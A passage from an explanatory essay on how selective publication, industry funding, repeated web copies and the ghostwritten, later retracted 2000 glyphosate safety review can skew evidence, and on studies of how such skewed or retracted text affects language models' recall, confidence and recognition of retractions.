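An invented example shows how much those missing studies can matter. Suppose a product is harmful and ten groups each run one small study of it, honestly and competently. Each study has a 30% chance of detecting the harm. If the product were safe, each would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. As expected, three studies find harm and seven find none. The sponsor publishes the seven and withholds the other three.

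A reader starts at even odds between "safe" and "harmful". A study that finds nothing has a probability of 0.95 if the product is safe and 0.70 if it is harmful, so it multiplies the odds on "safe" by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Seven such studies give

(0.95/0.70)^7 ≈ 8.5,

which is odds of 8.5 to 1, or about 89% for "safe".

A finding of harm is stronger evidence, because it is six times as likely if the product is harmful as if it is safe (0.30 against 0.05). Three such findings divide the odds on "safe" by 6³ = 216, so a reader of all ten studies has odds of 8.5/216, or about a 4% chance that the product is safe. The reader who saw only the seven studies that found no harm did the arithmetic correctly and trusted no bad study, and 89% would have been the right answer if those had been the only studies.

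Now let shops, news sites and health blogs restate each published study on 20 web pages. The 140 pages contain nothing that the seven papers didn't, so a reader of the pages should still be at 89%. A reader who counts every page as an independent study instead gets

(0.95/0.70)^140 ≈ 4 × 10^18,

or odds of about four quintillion to one that the product is safe. Publishing the three missing studies would no longer help, since dividing by 216 barely dents a number that size. In fact, a single reassuring study would do. Twenty pages about it, counted as 20 studies, multiply the odds by about 450 and outweigh all three findings of harm.

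Few people would count so crudely, but a reader who gave each extra copy only a tenth of the weight of a new study would still reach 99.8%. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models count repetitions in anything like this way.

A reader who knows how the sponsor chooses what to publish can correct for it. Suppose the sponsor keeps commissioning studies until seven have found nothing, then publishes those seven. This takes ten studies on average if the product is harmful, and between seven and eight if it is safe. The reader sees seven reassuring papers either way, so the papers are no evidence of safety and the reader should stay at 50%. A reader who only suspects this rule, and thinks it equally likely that the sponsor ran exactly seven studies and published them all, should end up at 61%, not 89%.

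Knowing how many studies were never published would help the reader most. If a public register shows that the sponsor started ten studies, and the reader knows that the sponsor withholds only unfavorable results, the absence of three papers is as informative as the papers would have been. The reader can then reach 4% without seeing them.

### A propagandist who tells only the truth

Unlike the sponsor in this example, American cigarette makers found a way in 1954 to mislead without hiding any studies. Their new research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasised research that suited the industry, including work by independent scientists. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this *selective sharing* and uses a computer simulation to test whether it can work by itself.

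The simulated scientists choose between two actions. They know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but they know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. (In the tobacco case, B could be telling people to stop smoking.) Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it *n* times, while those who favour A try A, which produces no evidence about B. All then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

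The policy makers do no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, hear from *k* of the scientists, and update in the same way. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to the policy makers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. These results are all real, and the policy makers take them at face value.

Chance supplies the propagandist with plenty of material. If B succeeds 55% of the time and each experiment consists of ten trials, about 26% of honest experiments will show fewer than five successes. A result with *x* successes in *n* trials multiplies a policy maker's odds on B by

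((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(2*x* − *n*).

With these numbers, each scientist whom the policy maker hears directly adds an average of +1 to the exponent. The results that the propagandist forwards add an average of −0.79 for every scientist in the community, including those the policy maker doesn't hear directly. If there are 20 scientists and all of them are testing B, the forwarded results add about −15.8 in each round, so the policy maker must listen to at least 16 of the 20 to drift towards the truth.

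The simulations produced much the same result. In many of them, the scientists all became convinced of the right answer while the policy makers became almost certain of the wrong one. Without a propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

Larger experiments weaken the strategy most, because they go wrong by chance less often. If each scientist ran 100 trials a round instead of ten, a policy maker would need to hear from only two of the 20 scientists. A bigger difference between A and B helps for the same reason. Adding scientists often makes things worse if policy makers still listen to the same number of them, because every new laboratory produces some unlucky results for the propagandist to collect. Slow scientific debate can also be harmful when the propagandist is winning, because it gives the propagandist more time to forward results.

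In the model, a policy maker can also hear an unlucky result from the scientist who got it and again from the propagandist, and counts it twice. Weatherall and colleagues regard this as realistic, but they also ran the simulations without double counting and found the propagandist weaker, especially against policy makers with many contacts. With 20 scientists running ten trials each, removing the double counting means a policy maker has to hear from nine scientists instead of 16. Spotting duplicates therefore helps a lot, even for someone who can't tell who is selecting the evidence.

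In another version of the model, the propagandist runs its own experiments and publishes only the ones in which B does badly. Its best strategy is to make each experiment as small as possible. With 1,000 trials, it can run 1,000 experiments of one trial each and publish the 450 or so failures, whereas a single experiment of 1,000 trials would almost certainly show that B is better. Extra independent scientists do help in this version, because the propagandist no longer uses their results. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy for a company, particularly when many scientists are working on a hard problem, because it costs less and nobody can dismiss the results as industry research.

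Selecting which results to report can slow people's progress towards the truth even when nobody wants to mislead them. The team replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. Policy makers who got all their news from this journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than those who saw two results picked at random, and the "fair" reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than random selection did.

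The policy makers in these simulations are unusually trusting, since they never question or adjust for the fact that the propagandist's news is always bad. The published averages also leave out the runs in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong action, which were at most a tenth of the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes models of this type as often highly idealised. This model gives good reason to think that selective sharing alone can produce a false belief, but it can't be used to work out how much of the delay in acting on tobacco was due to selective sharing, and how much to habit or the industry's political donations.

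### Paying for methods that suit

A company may be able to skew the evidence by choosing which researchers to fund, without choosing among their results. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner proposed this in 2017 and called it *industrial selection*. Their main example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers thought these drugs would also prevent heart attacks. They tested whether the drugs made the heartbeat regular, and found that they did. Companies funded this kind of study. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die. The companies didn't have to corrupt the first group of researchers, who believed in their method before any company funded it.

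*Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) describes Holman and Bruner's model, in which 20 scientists again choose between a better and a worse action. Each scientist has a fixed methodological slant, drawn at random from a bell curve, which makes their experiments more or less likely to favour a given answer. The company never alters anyone's data, but it funds scientists whose slant in its favour exceeds some threshold, and the money makes them more productive. Scientists also leave the field and others replace them.

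The outcome depends largely on how much the scientists' methods differ. If everyone works in the same way, the company has no reason to pick one scientist over another. The more methods vary, the less likely the community is to settle on the better action, even when the company's threshold is low and its funding modest. This is a problem for the many philosophers of science who recommend using a variety of methods to protect against bias.

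Public funding can make things worse if it rewards productivity, because company money has already made the favoured scientists more productive. Holman and Bruner found that a public funder could counter the effect by ignoring company-funded work when judging applicants. But the funder would have to know which work companies had paid for, and researchers often disclose this badly.

A variant of the ten-study example shows how this works when every result is published. Suppose half the laboratories use a method that detects the harm 10% of the time, and half use one that detects it 50% of the time, so the average is still 30%. Both methods give false alarms 5% of the time. Each half publishes ten studies, and six of the 20 report harm. Then a company pays the laboratories with the weaker method to publish 100 studies instead of ten. Now 15 of 110 studies report harm. A reader who assumes that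 each study had the average 30% chance of detecting the harm will again conclude that "safe" is 89% likely.

That takes a lot of money. If the company had paid for 50 studies instead of 100, the same reader would think there was only a 7% chance that the product was safe. A reader who accounted for the method each study used would be almost certain, from the original 110 papers, that the product was harmful.

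Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto objected that Holman and Bruner's company knows every scientist's slant in advance, which no real company could. In their own simulation, the company has to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists to fund. It still prevented agreement on the right answer in many runs, and again did better when methods varied more. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect. But only funded scientists produce results in this model, so a company that is the sole funder controls the whole literature, which is rarely true in reality. The company can also fund as many scientists as it likes. The two researchers want more modelling before anyone commits to funding research by lottery.

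Companies can apply the same approach to research topics. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings helped cigarette makers by drawing attention to another cause of the disease. *Industrial Distraction* (O’Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how companies fund and share accurate, often high-quality research that nonetheless misleads. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a possible modern case. It reports that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry concerned lack of exercise, while 10% concerned highly processed food. Exercise does matter to health, and how much those figures show depends on what publicly funded projects study.

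### Is funding a reason to doubt a study?

Companies often object that a study's funding doesn't prove the study wrong. This is correct for individual studies, and the evidence on quality gives it some support. Sponsored trials were blinded at least as well as others, and the difference in measured benefit within meta-analyses is small or uncertain. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no association between industry involvement and the size of the benefit in cardiovascular trials (a ratio of 1.01), though 88% of those trials had industry funding, which left few others for comparison. A reader who ignored all industry-funded research would therefore lose most of these trials.

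The objection can be true of every study on a list while the list still misleads. In the example, all seven published studies were honest and correctly reported that they had found nothing, so a more critical reading would find no errors in them. A company can go further and write a paper for academics to sign, but neither selective sharing nor industrial selection requires this.

Funding is therefore more useful as a reason to look for missing evidence than to reject published studies. A reader might check a trial register for studies that never appeared, or ask whether the published ones all measured heartbeats when researchers should have counted deaths. Checking documents for accuracy would not reveal these gaps, because a developer who removed every false statement from a training corpus would still leave in the seven papers and, if the 140 web pages summarised them faithfully, all of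 those pages too.

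## What happened to a company-written paper on the safety of glyphosate?

Monsanto, which made the weedkiller Roundup, appears to have written a safety review of Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, for outside scientists to sign. The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published the review in April 2000. The listed authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto, concluded that under present and expected conditions of use Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". A Monsanto employee had hoped the review would become "'the' reference on Roundup and glyphosate safety", Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes write in their 2025 Undark essay, *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*.

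### The emails and the retraction

In 2017 a lawsuit made internal Monsanto emails public. The plaintiffs blamed Roundup for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. One email, which KQED attributes to the executive William Heydens, was about how to produce a new paper cheaply. Monsanto would write it, and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens added: "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

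Heydens made that statement about fifteen years after the review came out, so by itself it is weak evidence of who drafted which paragraph. Kaurov and Oreskes also cite messages in which employees praised one another for "writing" the manuscript, which are stronger evidence. But New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" of a breach of its rule against ghostwriting.

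In 2018 three other glyphosate papers that listed Williams as an author received lengthy corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its part in the articles, but the 2000 review was left unchanged. *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, said he had received no complaint until July 2025. That complaint came from Kaurov, who studies scientific discourse at Victoria University of Wellington, and Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. They had been studying ghostwriting in general and were surprised to learn that nobody had asked for a retraction before. The editors investigated for a month, and the retraction notice appeared online in November 2025. Van den Berg conceded that the journal could have acted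 in 2017 and attributed the delay to "two parallel information streams not connecting earlier".

Most of van den Berg's reasons concern authorship. According to extracts in Nestle (2026), Monsanto employees may have helped to write the article without credit, and the authors may have taken undisclosed payment from the company. Nobody can now tell which conclusions came from whom. The one scientific reason is that the authors relied on unpublished Monsanto studies to conclude that glyphosate does not cause cancer, although other studies existed. Van den Berg "lost confidence in the results and conclusions" (quoted in IFLScience), but took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

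Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies any concealment. It points to the paper's acknowledgements, which thank Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and name key personnel who gave scientific support. The acknowledgements disclose Monsanto's involvement but don't address the charge that it hid who wrote the text.

A group of 66 researchers wants the retraction reversed. In their editorial, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that nobody has found a scientific weakness that would justify retraction. Their argument has some merit, since van den Berg identified no false result. But a review consists largely of judgements about which studies to include and believe, so readers have more reason to care who wrote it than who wrote up a set of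 measurements. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the decision.

### Hundreds of citations, few warnings

Kaurov and Oreskes published a study of the review's influence in September 2025. The review ranks in the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by number of citations. Clarivate's Web of Science, a citation database, lists 614 citations of it. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, gives 1,311 in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, presumably from a database that covers more publications.

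Kaurov and Oreskes write that the "vast majority" of papers citing the review give no warning about its origins. In a passage that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know quotes, they also write that the "vast majority" of policy documents "referenced it uncritically". Nobody outside Monsanto could have known about the emails before 2017, so there was nothing wrong with a 2005 paper citing the review without comment. The share of documents written since 2018 that give no warning would be a fairer measure of how well scientists correct the record.

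Kaurov and Oreskes found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still cited the review without caveats after 2017. Health New Zealand did too, in a 2024 guideline for public health officers, to support a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity. That claim is narrower than "does not cause cancer", and the review may well have been right about it, but officials in 2024 had many other sources they could have cited for it.

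Some older documents endorsed the review as well as citing it. In a 2011 publication, the Canadian Forest Service used it to answer a question about cancer and hormones, and wrote that reviews of this kind "provide the most credible and reliable sources of information".

Kaurov and Oreskes also examined the editing history of Wikipedia's articles on Roundup and glyphosate-based herbicides. Several editors had tried to add a note about who wrote the review, but more senior editors kept removing it, arguing that a peer-reviewed journal had published the review and never retracted it. In 2018 one frustrated editor asked why anyone needed this source when less controversial and more authoritative ones existed.

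The senior editors had applied a reasonable rule, since an encyclopedia that anyone can edit needs some test of what counts as a good source. But the rule made Wikipedia depend on a journal that had received no complaint. Citations of the review on Wikipedia have declined since the journal retracted it, according to AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*.

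This evidence doesn't measure how many people changed their minds because of the review. Shaw says that a 2016 report for New Zealand's environmental regulator cited the review and reached a similar conclusion, and infers that the review influenced it. The report's author could have reached that conclusion without the review. Kaurov and Oreskes also have a stake in whether the review was influential, because they asked for its retraction.

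### Two more reviews and a missed deadline

By June 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating two more glyphosate reviews from the journal *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. Larry Kier and David Kirkland wrote one, published in 2013. The other, *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate* by Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues (2015), covers fourteen long-term rodent studies. Kaurov told Retraction Watch that he considers these two more important to regulators than the 2000 review (*Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*). A 2018 US EPA document cites the 2013 and 2015 reviews.

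Heydens's email names Greim, Kier and Kirkland as people who might sign a future paper, so it isn't direct evidence of how anyone wrote these two reviews. The 2015 review lists a Monsanto employee, David Saltmiras, among its authors. Bayer calls the allegations "absurd", and Kirkland says the 2013 review "was not ghostwritten". However, the magazine *Mother Jones* obtained an EPA memo about a 2013 paper that found glyphosate safe. According to the magazine, the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto wrote the paper, told nobody and kept relying on it. The Society of Environmental Journalists summarises the magazine's report in *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026). Greim is one of the signatories who want the 2000 review reinstated.

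The EPA has long held that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in people. A federal appeals court ordered it to reconsider, and the agency missed its October 2026 deadline for finishing the review. In August it was still asking the public whether its list of published studies was complete, and it planned to finish a new assessment of the risks to human health in late 2026, according to *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (Aidala, 2026). By late September the expected date was early 2027, according to *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026). The agency kept taking comments until 23 November, and on 24 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and an ally were still trying to force it to regulate, according to *RFK Jr. Ally Says New Glyphosate Study 'Backs EPA Into A Corner'* (SEJ, 2026).

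On 25 June 2026, the US Supreme Court sided with Roundup's maker and blocked thousands of lawsuits that accused the company of failing to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*). A lawsuit about Roundup and cancer had made the emails public, so with fewer such cases, outsiders may find it harder to learn who wrote the next review.

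### How much rested on one review?

Regulators and several toxicologists say that the retraction changes little. When the emails came out in 2017, EFSA said that its experts had been "under no illusion" about the authors' links to industry. Its glyphosate assessment had about 700 references on toxicity to mammals, and the reviews in dispute at the time were two of them. Melanie Kah of the University of Auckland, who welcomed the retraction, points to hundreds of experimental studies and expects little effect on current decisions. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, says that reviews by agencies in the US, Canada, Japan, Germany and the European Union all reached the same conclusion.

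This reply is largely convincing about regulators. An agency that has the original animal studies loses little when it drops a summary of them. Two references out of 700 could still matter more than the proportion suggests if experts relied on them to interpret the others. Jones also notes that much of the safety data is in submissions to regulators instead of in journals. Manufacturers supply those submissions, so an assessment that dropped a review Monsanto wrote would still depend heavily on company tests.

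Scientists have studied glyphosate heavily, unlike mica. The problems in this case are slanted writing and slow correction. Experts also disagree about what the studies show. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. A large study of American agricultural workers, published in 2017, found no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

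In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses of glyphosate. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), they found strong evidence of cancer in animals and somewhat inconsistent evidence in people. The Center, which campaigns against pesticides, adds that the researchers re-examined much the same studies as the EPA, without running new experiments, but used a different protocol and reached the opposite conclusion.

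Part of the disagreement may arise because IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators ask whether it is likely to at the doses people receive. Shaw, whose position is in between, considers glyphosate a likely human carcinogen but thinks that residues in food pose a negligible cancer risk and that agricultural workers face a significantly greater one. A model that answered only "safe" or "carcinogenic" would leave out most of what the experts disagree about.

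Even the research on glyphosate has gaps. In September 2026, the EPA and the US health department agreed to look for more evidence on whole weedkiller formulations, the surfactants mixed into them, and how much glyphosate people take in. So it can be true that glyphosate has been studied for decades while a more specific question about a product on the shelf remains open.

### From the review to a language model

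Text from the 2000 review can reach a language model by several routes, most directly through the article itself. AgFunderNews found that, after the retraction, a quick Google search still turned up a copy, not marked as retracted, on a National Institutes of Health website. Some training corpora probably contain the article or its abstract, but nobody has shown this for a particular model.

The paper's claims can also reach a model through documents that cite it, and a retraction doesn't change those documents. If a developer deleted every retracted paper from a corpus, the hundreds of papers that cite this one would still be there, along with the Canadian answer about cancer and the New Zealand guideline. Kaurov and Oreskes have documented the citations, but it is an inference that training on these documents makes a model more confident that glyphosate is safe.

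Wikipedia probably matters more than its length suggests, because many developers train on it and other websites copy it. Kaurov told AgFunderNews that AI "inherits the biases from Wikipedia and other sites" and that nobody knows how long a model takes to reflect a correction. The removal of the notes is documented, but nobody has tested whether it changed any model's answers.

News articles and other web pages can distort the picture in the opposite direction. A commentator on JD Supra, a website for legal analysis, describes an AI-generated answer that called the retracted study a "cornerstone" of the EPA's current position. The New York Times had used the same word. The commentator concluded that such systems favour whatever appears most often, which is plausible, but one matching word can't establish where the answer came from. If the answer did copy press coverage, it exaggerated how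 much depended on the review. (Retraction Watch and Shaw both misreport IARC's verdict as "possibly" carcinogenic, which is a weaker category, so a model can also pick up errors that understate the risk.)

EFSA's reply is less reassuring about language models than about regulators, because EFSA's experts could read the company studies behind the review, while a model trained on public text mostly has the summaries. The 2000 review could therefore carry more weight in a corpus than it did in EFSA's assessment. This too is an inference, and nobody seems to have published a controlled test of what chatbots tell people about glyphosate, let alone one that removes the review and its copies from the training text.

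### Asking models about retracted papers

In 2025 Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues tested how ChatGPT handles retracted papers in general. They asked it to evaluate each of 217 articles 30 times, all of which had been retracted or flagged as doubtful. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned the retractions or doubts, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. ChatGPT rated some of the retracted papers as high quality. But the researchers had not asked it about retractions, so it might have had information about some of them without mentioning it.

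*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models that anyone can download on 161 retracted papers, chosen because they had attracted a lot of attention online. All the papers were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before each model's training data ended. Each model was given the papers' titles and abstracts, without access to the web.

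| Model | Retracted papers it recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 (12%) |

All three models missed the same 125 papers. All three recognised the same 14, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, so they had evidently learned something about a few famous cases. When they gave details, they usually got them wrong. When they answered "not retracted", they often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they had searched the text they were given rather than what they had learned in training.

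False alarms were rare. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 ordinary articles, and in the title-and-abstract version the models wrongly called an article retracted 28 times in nearly 49,000 usable answers. But a "not retracted" answer gives almost no reassurance, because GPT OSS gave it for 82% of the retracted papers and the models gave it for more than 99.9% of the sound ones. The answer therefore lowers the odds of a retraction by only about 18%. Someone who thought a well-known paper had a 10% chance of having been retracted should still put the chance at about 8% after getting that answer.

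The models also couldn't compensate for this by judging the quality of the papers. Thelwall gave them full articles and asked whether the methods contained any "clear errors". Gemma reported some in 97% to 100% of the articles, depending on the journal, and the other two models reported them in at least 58%. A model much better at judging methods would still have had trouble with the glyphosate review, because the main complaint was about who wrote it.

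Thelwall used one wording of the question and three fairly small models, and stronger models may do better. Thelwall chose famous retractions, which should have made the test easier. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives one example from another small model, OLMo 3, which answered confidently without properly accounting for a later retraction or revision.

Gemma 3 can't have learned in training that the glyphosate review was retracted, because its training data end in August 2024, fifteen months before the retraction. It could have learned about the emails, which had been public since 2017, but Thelwall's question would not have shown whether it connected them with the review. A chatbot that searches the web could find the retraction notice if it looks for one and doesn't stop at a copy of the review that isn't marked as retracted.

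## Does more text on one side make a model more confident?

Hundreds of documents repeat or cite the glyphosate review that Monsanto appears to have written. Training on them could affect a model in three ways. The model might *recall* the review's claim, completing "Roundup does not pose a health risk to" with "humans". It might *assert* the claim, answering "yes" when asked whether Roundup is safe. Or it might be *confident* of the claim, putting the chance that Roundup is safe at 95% instead of 60%, or leaving out "probably".

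A model's recall of a text, the answers it gives, and its confidence in those answers can each change without the others. A model that can recite a 1950s cigarette advertisement word for word may still answer that smoking causes cancer, and a model can answer "yes" while giving that answer only a 55% chance of being right. Most experiments measure just one of the three. There is good evidence that repetition improves recall and some evidence that one-sided text changes what models assert, but much less evidence about confidence.

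### What next-word training rewards

In the earlier example, "safe" followed "Mica in food is" 90% of the time, and training rewarded a model most for giving it that same probability. More generally, if a word follows in a fraction *f* of cases and the model gives it probability *p*, the model pays an avoidable penalty of

*f* ln(*f*/*p*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*)),

which is zero only when *p* = *f*. With *f* at 90%, a cautious model that says 50% pays 0.37 more than it needs to, and an overconfident one that says 99% pays 0.14 more. So this stage of training discourages exaggeration as well as caution, but it measures both against the text. If shops add 900 pages that say "safe", the best forecast rises from 90% to 99% without a single new study.

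A user may not see a change in a model's confidence. A program that always picks the most likely next word will print "safe" whether that word's probability is 51% or 99%. More text on one side could therefore raise the model's confidence without changing its answer, or change the answer by shifting the probability only slightly.

Models also learn more than frequency from their training text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would have favored neither, but the trained models tended to favor the correct one. Judging by the title, the likely reason is that correct solutions follow shared rules, which a model can store more compactly than unrelated mistakes.

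That is less encouraging for mica than for arithmetic, because no rule lets a model work out from the rest of its corpus whether mica harms the kidneys. If the correct solutions have an advantage because they are consistent, reassuring product text may have it too, since it tends to be consistent whether or not it is true.

### More documents, better recall

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in 12 languages. Because the model's training corpus is public, they could measure how often each fact appeared in it by counting the documents that mention both the fact's subject and its answer.

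After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 helps recall about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The relationship was weak after 41 billion tokens but strong by 125 billion.

Frequency is less useful for predicting whether the model will recall a particular fact. For each language, the team looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English, a cutoff of 108 documents sorted 82% of the facts correctly. But the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, so guessing "recalled" every time would have done nearly as well. The model also recalled some facts that were rare in a given language, mostly because they were common in English.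 This transfer was limited and typically involved names.

The study has two other limits that matter for safety claims. It counted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, whatever the document said about them. This hardly matters for capital cities, but EFSA's opinion on mica uses the words "mica" and "safety" many times, and the panel concluded that it could not assess mica's safety. The study also used facts with known answers and didn't measure the model's confidence in them. Frequency could correlate strongly with recall even if the model had low confidence in the common claims it recalled.

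### Where "certainly" and "95%" come from

A model's stated confidence may be partly a matter of style. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted percentages and expressions of certainty in different types of text. The figure 100% was extremely common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who said they were completely sure, while 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Verbal expressions of certainty also varied by type of text.

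Later stages of training can also affect how confident a model sounds. The team examined 10,000 examples from each of four datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. In three of the four, words that strengthen a statement outnumbered words that weaken it, although ambiguous words were usually more common than either.

Developers also train models with *reward models*, programs that imitate human raters by scoring answers. Ulmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training on such scores would teach a model to drop "probably" regardless of the evidence. The effect on the percentages models state may be different. Another study they cite found that these percentages became better calibrated after training on human ratings, while the models' internal probabilities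 became less well calibrated.

To see whether models' wording resembles that of the corpora, the team put 100 questions from each of several subject areas to six commercial models. They ranked expressions of certainty by how often the models used them and compared this ranking with the one from the corpora. The rank correlations were between 0.33 and 0.53, so, ignoring ties, about two-thirds to three-quarters of all pairs of expressions had the same order in both. The correlations for percentages were weaker, from 0.06 to 0.47.

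This is modest evidence that training text shapes how models express confidence. The researchers could not confirm that any of the models had trained on these corpora. Any fluent writer of English would also likely show some correlation, because "probably" is more common than "a slight yet plausible chance" almost everywhere.

In a second, more telling test, the team asked the same models 250 trivia questions in different role-played situations, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The models' calibration changed drastically even though the questions were identical, so something other than what the models knew about the answers was affecting how sure they sounded.

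If style matters this much, commercial text could raise a model's stated confidence even without outnumbering other text. Advertisers rarely hedge the way toxicologists do, so a model that answers a question about edible glitter in the style of the pages that sell it will sound sure. This is a guess, but researchers could check it with a method from *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026). For each answer, the method retrieves the ten training examples most relevant to the question and its answer, and the ten most relevant to the request for a confidence rating and the rating given. It then estimates which group had more influence on the rating. If the second group usually had more influence, the model would mostly have learned how people express confidence.

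Stated confidence reflects accuracy as well as style, however. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. When the researchers compared a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 94% to 96% of the time. These figures are imprecise because the models made only 17 errors between them, but the link between confidence and accuracy was clear. Stated confidence was also fairly stable, changing by 4 to 8 percentage points on average when the researchers reworded the request.

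The team also measured confidence by generating three more answers to each question and checking whether they agreed with the first, but this worked less well. For four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. This would be expected if the training text repeated a misconception, although Meyer and colleagues did not trace the errors to any text. Asking a chatbot the same question several times is therefore a poor way to check whether it has learned a popular error. Trivia is also an easier case than mica, because somebody has usually written down the right answer to a trivia question and nobody has done so for mica.

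### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Two estimates of 50% can rest on very different amounts of evidence, as in the earlier example of the two coins. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models make this distinction. It separates a belief's *content*, the prediction, from its *weight*, the number of new observations the prediction is worth.

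Weight shows up only when new evidence arrives. Suppose 64 tosses gave 75% heads and 16 further tosses give 25%. Leaving out a small correction for the starting assumption, the estimate should fall to

(64 × 75% + 16 × 25%) / 80 = 65%.

If the estimate falls further than that, the model is treating the first 64 tosses as fewer than 64, and if it falls less, as more than 64.

The researchers presented the same 64 tosses in two ways, either listing every result or just stating the number of heads and tails. They tested nine downloadable models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Depending on the model and the wording of the question, the list had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary had the weight of 9 to 151. In the example above, a weight of 9 would lower the estimate to 43%, while a weight of 151 would leave it at 70%. The largest models were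 no closer to the right weight than the smallest.

In the three smallest models, the number of tosses in the summary made surprisingly little difference. A summary of 64 tosses should have eight times the weight of a summary of eight tosses, but it had only 0.7 to 3.5 times the weight.

Li and colleagues propose that these models hold an answer without any record of how much evidence supports it, and have to recover the amount by rereading the text they were given. Reasoning in writing helped a great deal. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Two commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

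All of this evidence was in the prompt, so a model could reread it. A model that answers a question about mica from its training has no list of studies to reread. If the researchers' explanation extends to training, such a model might store the answer "safe" with no indication of whether 40 experiments or none support it. The researchers came closest to testing an answer without evidence when they directly changed a model's internal activity so that it gave a particular prediction. In two small models, 16 new tosses removed most of the change, while a passage about a library left it in place. In a third model, the change lasted about as well as an ordinary belief.

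So a belief with no evidence behind it may be easy to change in one model and hard to change in another. The researchers suggest training two copies of a model to make the same prediction, one from examples that resemble evidence and the other from the probability alone, then seeing which revises it faster. This would test much more directly whether models learn how well supported a claim is or only what it says.

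### Chinese state media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the closest demonstration that an interested institution, in this case a government, can shift models through their training text. It reports six studies, five of them about China.

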